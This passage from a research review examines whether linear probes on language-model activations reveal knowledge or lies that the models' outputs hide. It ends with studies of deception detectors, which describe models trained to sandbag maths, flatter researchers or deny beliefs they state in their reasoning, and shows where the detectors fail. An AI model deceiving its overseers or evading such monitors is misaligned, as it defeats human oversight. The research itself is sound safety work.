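K is the AUROC within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success. If K = 1, every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, which the paper calls perfect knowledge.

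External scoring methods use only the model's token probabilities, while internal ones can also use its activations. The study compares three external methods with one internal method:

- the probability that the model generates the answer, P(a | q)
- the same probability normalised for length, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities
- P(True), measured by asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct
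- a linear probe on the activation after the model has processed the question and the proposed answer

If the probe gives a significantly higher average K than every external method, the model has hidden knowledge by this definition. Comparing answers to the same question also removes a common confound, because a probe that only detects difficult questions can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a question.

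### Four scores for the Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. With two correct and four incorrect answers, there are eight pairs to rank. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
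| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model gives "Volvo" a higher probability than every wrong answer except "BMW", so three pairs are correct. "Volvo Buses" has the lowest probability and adds no correct pairs. Normalising for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves two correct pairs.

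P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, for a result of 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", and counting the tie as half would raise the result to 5.5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it scores every answer below 0.5, so with a cut-off at 0.5 it would reject both correct answers.

The example illustrates the calculation well, but it is weak evidence that the model knows the answers. A rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly, because both correct answers contain "Volvo".

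### The gap in three models

The full study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous.

Each model produced its most likely answer and 1,000 randomly sampled answers per question. For 64% of the questions, these did not include the dataset's answer, so the researchers added it by hand. Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, then judged which answers were correct.

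The probe had a higher average K than every external method in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and all the differences were statistically significant. The average relative gap between the probe and the best external method was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

P(True) was always the best external method. Llama's gap is small because its P(True) scores were much better than its generation probabilities. Llama can therefore often identify a correct answer that it is unlikely to generate.

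Even when the gap in K is large, using a probe to choose answers may improve accuracy only slightly. Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose one of the sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy from 22.1% to 25.4% for Llama, but only from 22.7% to 23.7% for Gemma, which had the largest gap in K. K counts every pair, so it can rise a lot when a correct answer moves from 150th place to 10th, but the probe chooses a correct answer only if it ranks one first.

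### Correct answers that never appeared

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues also found that 7.2% of the questions met a stricter set of conditions: the model produced no correct answer in any wording, its probability of generating the dataset's answer was below 1%, and the probe ranked every pair correctly.

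"Never sampled" does not mean impossible. If an answer has probability p, a model fails to produce it in 1,000 attempts with probability

(1 − p)^1000

If a model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that the answer never appears in 1,000 samples is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 37% for p = 0.001, 5% for p = 0.003 and 0.004% for p = 0.01. The missing answers therefore probably had probabilities below about 0.003, which is surprisingly low for answers that the probe ranks first.

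The classifier and the answers may disagree partly because the two methods give the model different tasks. To write "Volvo Buses", the model has to produce the name from the question alone. The probe reads the activations after the model has processed the name, so the model only needs to recognise that it fits. People have a similar difficulty when a word is on the tip of their tongue, as Gekhman and colleagues point out. P(True) is the fairest external comparison because it also gives the model the proposed answer.

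The added answers come from the database Wikidata, whereas the others come from the model. In the probe's training data, the correct examples exactly matched the Wikidata answer, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual wording more likely. The probe may therefore have learned something about how database names look.

This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because many of the sampled wrong answers must also be well-formed names. The study's counts imply more than 200 different answers per question about spouses. A good control would be to add wrong names from Wikidata that the model never produced either, and count how often the probe ranks one of them first.

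### Does the model know the answer?

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and used about 200 more to choose its layer. P(True) used no labelled examples. The researchers removed overlapping facts from the training data, so the probe can't have memorised who makes the Volvo B58. But it could have learned regularities that hold for many questions, such as that married people often share a surname. A text classifier trained on the same pairs would show how well such regularities alone separate correct from incorrect answers.

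The definition also requires the probe to beat *every* external method, and the study tested only three, all untrained. A researcher could fit a logistic regression to combine the three external scores, or train a prefix for the P(True) question with the probe's labels. The probe did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, so a fair test wouldn't need much data. If a trained external method matched the probe, the information would be available in the output probabilities and so would not be hidden in the paper's sense.

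However, a general bias towards "correct" can't explain the gap, because K, like the AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. This makes the result more robust than comparisons between a probe and written answers.

### When the answer is lost at the threshold

Such a bias explains most of the gap that Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, logical premises and a possible conclusion, and asked it whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

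The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe tested on logical structures absent from its training data had an AUROC of 0.964. This looks like a striking case of hidden knowledge until one examines the margin between the two possible answers,

m = log [P(YES) / P(NO)]

which needs no probe and no training. The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But the margins were centred 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and the model says "YES" whenever m is positive. The ranking was mostly right, while the threshold was in the wrong place.

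Villuri and colleagues then replaced the threshold of zero with one fitted to other logical structures, which raised accuracy to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.9%. The margins moved to the threshold and kept much the same ranking.

In the larger Qwen3-8B, the probe barely outperformed the margin, with an AUROC of 0.989 against 0.980. When the model could answer freely, however, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO", and its accuracy was 84.8%. Applying a fitted threshold to the margin instead gave an accuracy of 94.2%.

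Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their evidence supports this for yes/no questions about logic. Tao and colleagues reached a similar view of factual questions when they found correct answers among a model's most probable tokens. But Villuri and colleagues' conclusion doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, which remains when the external scores only have to rank the answers.

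Another of their results is more worrying for studies of open-ended answers. When models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten surface features of the text predicted correctness on new data at least as well as the probes did. *Inside-Out* has no such text classifier, and this result makes that omission more important.

### Follow-up studies of factual knowledge

Another way to test a claim of hidden knowledge is to train the probe on a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They then trained probes to predict the same labels from other models' activations. If another model's activations work just as well, the first probe may only detect how hard the question is.

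On the full test sets, other models' activations were usually as good as a model's own at predicting whether it would answer correctly. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal that one model will succeed also predicts that another will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that only one of two models answered correctly. On these, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage for mathematics.

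This supports the idea that models have some information of their own about whether they can recall a fact, but the effect is modest. It also concerns a different claim from the one in *Inside-Out*, because predicting that a model will get a question wrong doesn't require any information about the right answer.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used only behavioural tests to separate facts that a model had not stored from facts that it had stored but could not recall. It tested 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that recall is the main bottleneck. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not state directly. This agrees with the finding that models can fail to produce facts they have stored.

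None of this establishes that the fact was in the training data. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) could check this because it used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 70% to 76% of multiple-choice questions about facts in the data, and about 33% of those about events after its release.

The linear probing score was 80% to 83% for facts in the training data and 61% to 64% for events after the training data ends. The models can't have stored those later events, so part of the score probably reflects how plausible an answer is. The two ranges are hard to compare precisely because the researchers kept only the questions about later events that the models had always failed in an open-ended test.

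The paper also compares a probing score of 84% for rare facts with 54% for the model's behaviour. The 84% is the average score that the probe gives to correct answers, not the share of questions it gets right, so the 30-point difference doesn't measure hidden knowledge.

### One probe for the right answer, another for the model's answer

A probe can also predict the wrong answer a model is about to give. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same activations, a knowledge probe to predict the correct option and a prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. The prediction probe was often more than 90% accurate, so the activations contained information about both.

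The knowledge probe's advantage over the model's own answers varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: answers | Qwen2.5-7B: gain with probe | Llama-3.1-8B: answers | Llama-3.1-8B: gain with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (social bias) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
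| MMLU STEM (knowledge) | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (knowledge) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

There were almost no gains on the knowledge benchmarks, although we might expect large ones if the models were hiding a great deal of factual knowledge. This result doesn't contradict *Inside-Out*, because a multiple-choice question lists the correct answer and the model only has to recognise it. Together, the two results suggest that the main difficulty is recalling an answer.

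The large gains on BBQ may arise simply because the probes learned from their labels that "undetermined" is often correct. It is the correct option in about half of the questions, because the text doesn't identify which person the question refers to. Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues instead suggest that the model overrides what it has encoded because it prefers definite answers. Giving the model a few examples where "undetermined" is correct, or explaining in the prompt when to choose it, would show how much of the gap remains.

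Park and colleagues also found that the angle between the two probes' weights rose from 60–80 degrees in the middle layers to nearly 90 degrees in the late ones. They interpret this as a separation between what the model knows and what it predicts. The angle is only weak support for this, because the steering experiments showed that probes can point in very different directions even when they predict the same label. They then moved the activations so that the predicted option matched the knowledge probe's output, and report that this made the answers more accurate. The adjustment uses information from the probe's labelled data, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge.

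### Gaps that depend on the labelling rule

*Structured but Silent* reported that a probe was 26 percentage points more accurate than a prompt with four examples on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap was similar or larger for three other models, at 22 to 41 points including statistical uncertainty. On Llama, the probe was right and the prompt wrong for 29.6% of the requests, and the reverse was true for 3.6%.

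The three dimensions that make up this classification contributed very unequally:

| Does the request … | Probe | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| need outside information? | 97.3% | 78.8% |
| need calculation or other processing? | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| change something, such as a booking? | 99.2% | 98.0% |

The gap almost disappears in the last row, where a simple rule in the prompt determines the answer. The label depends only on the verbs, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user wants to book one. The first dimension is harder to define. Information counts as available if the request contains it or if the model can be expected to know it, and people could disagree about where to draw this line. The probe had 1,600 examples showing where the line falls in this dataset, and the prompt had four.

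This pattern suggests that the gap partly reflects knowledge of the labelling rule, although the first dimension may just be harder to put into words. According to the paper, other prompts or further training might produce better answers.

Training the model itself with the labels tests this explanation more directly. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, compared probes with written answers on yes/no questions about images of documents, charts and simple shapes. The probes learned from about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples per task. The researchers then trained all the language layers of Qwen2.5-VL 32B on each task and measured the gap again, in percentage points:

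| Task | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 24.8 | 4.3 |
| Parts of a document | 26.4 | 9.5 |
| Spelling of a word | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| Comparisons in a chart | 7.1 | 5.6 |

Training closed more than four fifths of the gap between the classifier and the model's answers for colours and shapes, but only about a third for spelling. Kawasaki and colleagues stress that training never closed the gap completely. But the reduction also means that the original gaps greatly overstated how much the model could not express once it had learned the task.

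The choice of questions may also have widened the original gaps. The researchers kept only examples that a smaller model from the same family had answered incorrectly. If the larger model makes similar mistakes in its written answers, this selection lowers the scores for those answers more than it lowers the probes' scores.

### When the answers beat the probe

In other cases, the model's answers are better than the probe's predictions. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2026) used 11,386 pairs of search queries and passages that people had graded for relevance from 0 to 3. Six models graded the same pairs, and linear probes predicted the grades from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

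The table gives the agreement with the human grades as Cohen's κ. The lenient test counts grades 1 to 3 as relevant, and the strict test only grades 2 and 3. The last column uses all four grades and penalises large errors more heavily. In each cell, the probe's score comes before that of the model's answers:

| Model | Lenient | Strict | All grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.43 |
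| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.43 / 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 / 0.19 | 0.25 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.26 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.38 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.39 / 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.33 / 0.19 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.32 / 0.24 |

Qwen2.5-7B's answers scored higher than its probes on all three measures, although the probes were trained on labelled examples and the prompt contained none. On the strict test, the 0.06 difference is larger than either score's standard deviation across the five parts of the test data. The other two differences are smaller than this variation, so the advantage on those measures is uncertain. A paired comparison on the same queries would be more informative.

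Differences in how the models used the scale seem to explain much of the pattern. People gave 68.3% of the passages the lowest grade, and Qwen2.5-7B gave it to 66.2%. Aya gave the highest grade to 37.0% of the passages for which it produced a usable answer, while people gave it to 5.7%. A model that grades too high can still rank the passages well but have a low κ. The gap for Aya may therefore be another threshold problem, and comparing the probabilities of the four grades would test this.

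A probe might do worse than the model it reads for several reasons. The dataset has only 54 queries, and the researchers rightly kept all passages for a query together, so the probes learned from few distinct information needs. Each probe also used a single layer and could only compute a weighted sum. Finally, the study's prompt template has the model write "final score" before the grade, so the model can keep processing the passage after the point where the probe reads the activation.

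A linear classifier could still recover Qwen2.5-7B's choice from the final activation just before the grade, so the study does not show that the model makes judgements without representing relevance.

### What to test next

If both methods fail, the information may be absent, but the test has to rule out other reasons for the failure. Villuri and colleagues built such a test from a maze in which an ant follows instructions such as "move 3 units left". The task is to decide whether the ant ends up at a given position. The wrong positions are the correct end points of other paths, so the position alone doesn't reveal the answer, and a probe given only the position performed at chance (AUROC 0.500).

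On long paths, the AUROC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. On paths of two or three steps, it was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe. The short paths serve as a positive control because the same kind of probe detected something when the task was easier. This makes the probe's failure on long paths better evidence that the model had not worked out the position, although a nonlinear probe might still find more.

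The table lists the explanations to consider for each combination of scores. "High" means clearly above chance.

| Probe | Prompt | Competing explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model uses the information to answer; both methods rely on the same surface cue; the probe finds information that the model doesn't use. | Test both on minimal pairs without the cue. If both still succeed, change the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the answers change. |
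| High | Low | A biased threshold or an unsuitable answer format spoils a good ranking; the probe learned the labelling rule or a confound; the output doesn't reflect the information. | Compute the AUROC from the probabilities of the options. If it is also low, train a prompt and a text-only classifier with the probe's labels. If the probe still does much better, intervene on the activations. |
| Low | High | The probe uses the wrong layer, token or label, or has too few examples; the model works out the answer while writing; a bias in the answers happens to suit the test. | Balance the correct answers and repeat the prompt. Then compare probes at the end of the prompt and just before the answer, with more training data and different labels. |
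| Low | Low | The information is absent; the task around the question is too demanding and the probe is unsuitable; the labels are wrong. | Give the model an easy question in the same format, and train the same kind of probe on an easier version of the task. Check the labels by hand. |

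## An application: detecting false and deceptive statements

Lie detection is hard for both methods. A researcher who suspects a model of lying can't find out just by asking it, because its answer might also be a lie. A probe uses the model's activations instead, but training it requires examples of lies and honest statements, and a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Researchers usually infer what a model believes from its answers in another situation, so they still have to trust some of its answers when they use a probe.

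Here, a model "believes" a statement if it represents the statement as true and relies on it in its answers.

### Falsehood, belief and intent

A statement can be false, the model can represent it as false, and the model can intend to deceive. These are three different labels. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| The model writes | False? | Represented as false? | Meant to deceive? |
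|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney", which it takes to be correct | yes | no | no |
| "Sydney", as the wrong answer of a character in a story | yes | yes | no |
| "Sydney", to mislead the user | yes | yes | yes |
| "Canberra", to mislead the user, because it takes Sydney to be the capital | no | yes | yes |
| "Sydney is the largest city", to suggest that it is also the capital | no | no | yes |

If a dataset contains only honest correct answers and deliberate false ones, the three labels are identical, so a probe trained on it could be detecting any of them.

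*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false when it makes it. The model need not intend to deceive, but believing the contrary only in some other conversation isn't enough. This definition excludes the last two rows of the table. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Even a perfect probe for false statements would miss this kind of deception.

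### Early truth probes

The first probes in this field were trained to tell true statements from false ones. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They trained an MLP probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B.

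Prompting OPT with three or five labelled examples gave an accuracy of only 54%. Azaria and Mitchell had corrected for the model's bias towards "true" by moving the cut-off to the average score, so the threshold doesn't explain this result. However, the comparison with the probe is uneven, because the probe was trained on about 5,000 labels.

Burns and colleagues avoided truth labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe gives the two versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

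(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. With 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01, and with 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25.

Truth satisfies these conditions, but so do other properties. Suppose each question mentions that Alice thinks the answer is yes. Only one version of each question then agrees with Alice, so a probe for Alice's opinion can have just as low a loss. The method removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, the wording "Yes" or "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false, so the researcher still needs evidence of which end of the direction means "true".

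### The negation test and possible replies

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges cover three layers:

| Training data | Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics | Original | 81–83% | 72–77% |
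| Other topics | Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| All topics, plus negated statements from the other column's topic | Negated | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The probes' accuracy on negated facts was below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than truth itself.

The probes may have detected word association, the confound in the earlier example of "Bokaro" and "India". Negating a statement reverses its truth value but not the association between its words, so a probe that relied only on word association and got 82% of the original statements right would get about 18% of the negated ones right. The observed 37% to 41% is between this and the 82% expected of a truth probe, so the probes may have picked up a mixture of truth and word association.

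A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't learn to separate association from truth, so its failure on negations doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of truth. Even the expanded training set for the facts test contained only 550 negated statements among more than 16,000, about 3%. A balanced set would be a better test. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites later work that proposed different geometries. Marks and Tegmark, in a paper first released in 2023, modelled truth as one linear direction, while Bürger and colleagues used a two-dimensional subspace. The second dimension could represent a signal that reverses under negation.

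Levinstein and Herrmann's broader objection is that a supervised probe may always have learned something else that correlates with its labels, and more training data doesn't rule this out. They also think that asking the model what it believes isn't enough. The model can give whatever answer its training made likely, without using any internal record of its beliefs, and anything in the prompt can affect that answer.

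They leave open whether language models have beliefs and treat the question as empirical. They expect systems to track the truth in many contexts because doing so helps them achieve other goals. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that truth could help with predicting text, because a sentence calling a claim a misconception is more likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" than to follow a true statement.

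### From truth to deceptive intent

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, looked for deception instead of falsehood. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

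The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of responses in unrelated chats, it detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider probes promising for future monitoring but conclude that current performance is "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

The catch rate now looks too high for at least one dataset. Cooney and colleagues reproduced the method and found that the released code set the threshold differently from the published description. A response's score is the average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled all the tokens and used the score that 1% of them exceed.

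This can inflate the catch rate. Suppose that of 100 ordinary responses, 98 have 300 tokens each and low scores, and two have five tokens each and high scores. Only 0.03% of the tokens have high scores, so the threshold stays low, but both short responses, 2% of the total, are false alarms. The correction lowered the catch rate on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. It doesn't affect the AUROCs.

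A 1% false-positive rate on unrelated chats also may not hold for stories or role-play. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained with the original pair of prompts flagged many harmless examples of fiction.

### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested this kind of probe on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. With the original prompts, the average AUROC was 0.689, and individual results ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The best single pair of prompts raised the average to only 0.721.

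They then wrote prompts for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best of these for each dataset gave an average score of 0.797. This figure is inflated because they chose using the test scores, but luck doesn't explain the whole gain. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. The matching probe also beat the original on synthetic examples of 12 of the 16 kinds of deception.

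In one of their examples, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks about software problems with the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with prompts about overt lies classified the same answer as honest. The original probe may have detected the pressure to deceive rather than actual deception.

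Kumar's experiments on four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, support the same conclusion. Probes distinguished answers to factual questions given under an honest system prompt from those given under a deceptive one, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. But in 29% to 41% of the deceptive-prompt cases, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 1.000 for the successful lies and 0.998 for these correct answers. The probe was therefore detecting the situation the deceptive prompt created, not whether the answer was false.

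That could reflect an intention to deceive or a retained trace of the instruction. A word-count classifier did little better than chance, and slightly worse than chance on the two largest models. This result doesn't settle the question, because a classifier that saw the system prompts could have separated the classes easily, and the activation at the last token can draw on those prompts through self-attention.

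### Changes of style and domain

Kumar also told the models to answer in the style of a pirate, a robot or a child, among others. Probes trained on plain answers did much worse on these. Averaged over eight styles, the AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest one. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. These are the results for the largest model:

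| Style not used in training | Plain training, layer 27 | Plain training, layer 34 | Training with four other styles, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Kumar credits better training data for the improvement from chance to near-perfect detection, but the first probe also used a different layer. At the same layer, the additional styles raised the average only from 0.921 to 0.983, so most of the improvement has another cause, probably the choice of layer. The 4-billion-parameter model's plain probe also scored 0.542 on robotic answers in one experiment and 0.993 in the other, and the paper explains such differences only for the larger model.

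Training on several styles is still sensible, since it helped on every style that left room for improvement. But this improvement doesn't show that the probe detects deception. As Kumar acknowledges, the new probe may only be detecting a more robust trace of the deceptive prompt.

Transfer between kinds of deception was worse. Besides the factual questions, Kumar used role-play scenarios and examples from a benchmark called MASK, in which the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. On the largest model, every probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own kind of data:

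| Trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.147 means the ranking was mostly reversed. Retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the new data didn't help on average. Kumar concludes that each domain needs its own probe.

The failed transfer is good evidence that these probes have not found a universal deception direction. Kumar's other argument against a single direction is weaker. It treats probes that used only the first principal component of the activations, which had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80, as a test of whether one direction is enough. But every linear probe uses a single direction, and the ordinary linear probes scored at least 0.998. The lower scores show only that the direction that separates the statements differs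 from the one along which the activations vary most.

Kumar also tested whether the probes merely detect the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing what this uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes are unlikely to be detecting only uncertainty.

### How to verify a hidden belief

Most studies prompt a model to lie and check what it believes by asking again without that prompt. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Cooney and colleagues built their prompted test, Varied Deception, in a similar way, from trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They repeated these questions under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. Half of the lying prompts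 also told the model to stand by its lie. A reply labeled as a lie still might not be one, because a model playing a role might adopt the false belief.

Errors in the answer key can also cause true answers to be labelled as lies. Cooney and colleagues examined a dataset in which models answer questions under pressure to avoid causing harm. An automated check disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

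It is harder to verify that a model is lying when it has been trained to lie. If researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green, it may be lying, it may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned a reflex that involves no belief. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour. They found limited evidence that most of these models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Detectors may therefore score poorly on such models because statements were wrongly labelled as lies, rather than because the detectors are bad.

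They trained 13 new models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, both of which write out their reasoning before answering. There were seven hidden behaviours:

- avoiding help that could increase animal suffering
- giving flattering feedback to apparent Anthropic researchers
- inventing citations on AI safety
- promoting itself over other models
- assuming that the user is female
- assuming that the user is male
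- deliberately failing at mathematics in English

One behaviour worked reliably on only one of the two Qwen models. To train each model, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected responses generated with that prompt. They had another model edit the responses for consistency, then trained Qwen on the edited responses without the prompt. The finished models mention the behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

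The researchers checked the beliefs in two ways. First, they kept only the responses whose reasoning contained a clear sign of the belief. In one such response, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny this, then told the user that it had no such information.

This isn't enough, because the training data included such reasoning and the model might only be repeating it. The second check therefore used new tasks in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it. For example, when translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender, the model that assumed a female user wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. Across such tasks, the gender models followed the trained belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

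These results make a mere reflex less likely. However, the researchers ran this second check only on the gender and mathematics models, so the written reasoning is the only evidence for the other seven of the 13.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- **Judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the conversation, including the model's reasoning but not the system prompt, and rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the model lied. A score of at least 8 counts as a lie.
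- **Log-probability classifier:** After the suspicious answer, the model gets 50 unrelated yes/no questions. A logistic regression uses the 50 values of log P(yes) − log P(no) to predict whether the answer was a lie.
- **Instruction-pair probe:** This is the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with the corrected threshold.
- **Follow-up probe:** The researchers ask "did you lie in the last message?" and train a probe on the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". In the training data, some lying models confess and others deny it, so the probe can't rely on the spoken answer alone.

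They set the thresholds of the last three so that each flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, and measured balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest answers equal weight.

They tested the detectors on prompted lies from 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The judge had a median balanced accuracy of 0.95, and the other three had medians between 0.81 and 0.84. Which of the two probes did better depended on the model. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.95 on Gemma 4 31B and the follow-up probe scored 0.68, but on the largest Qwen 3.5 model tested they scored 0.86 and 0.92, respectively.

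The judge failed on some older models. It scored 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.52 on Gemma 2 9B and about 0.60 on two Gemma 3 models. The other three detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.84 on these models. The judge probably failed because these models don't write out their reasoning, so it gets only a wrong answer to a trivia question and can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. These models are also among the least capable in the comparison, so their low scores contribute to the judge's upward trend.

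On the 13 trained models, the detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse. The table gives medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Log-probability classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

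The size of the drop is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues say that the prompted scores come from the same base models, but elsewhere they report 0.93 and 0.88 for the follow-up probe on those two, well above 0.81.

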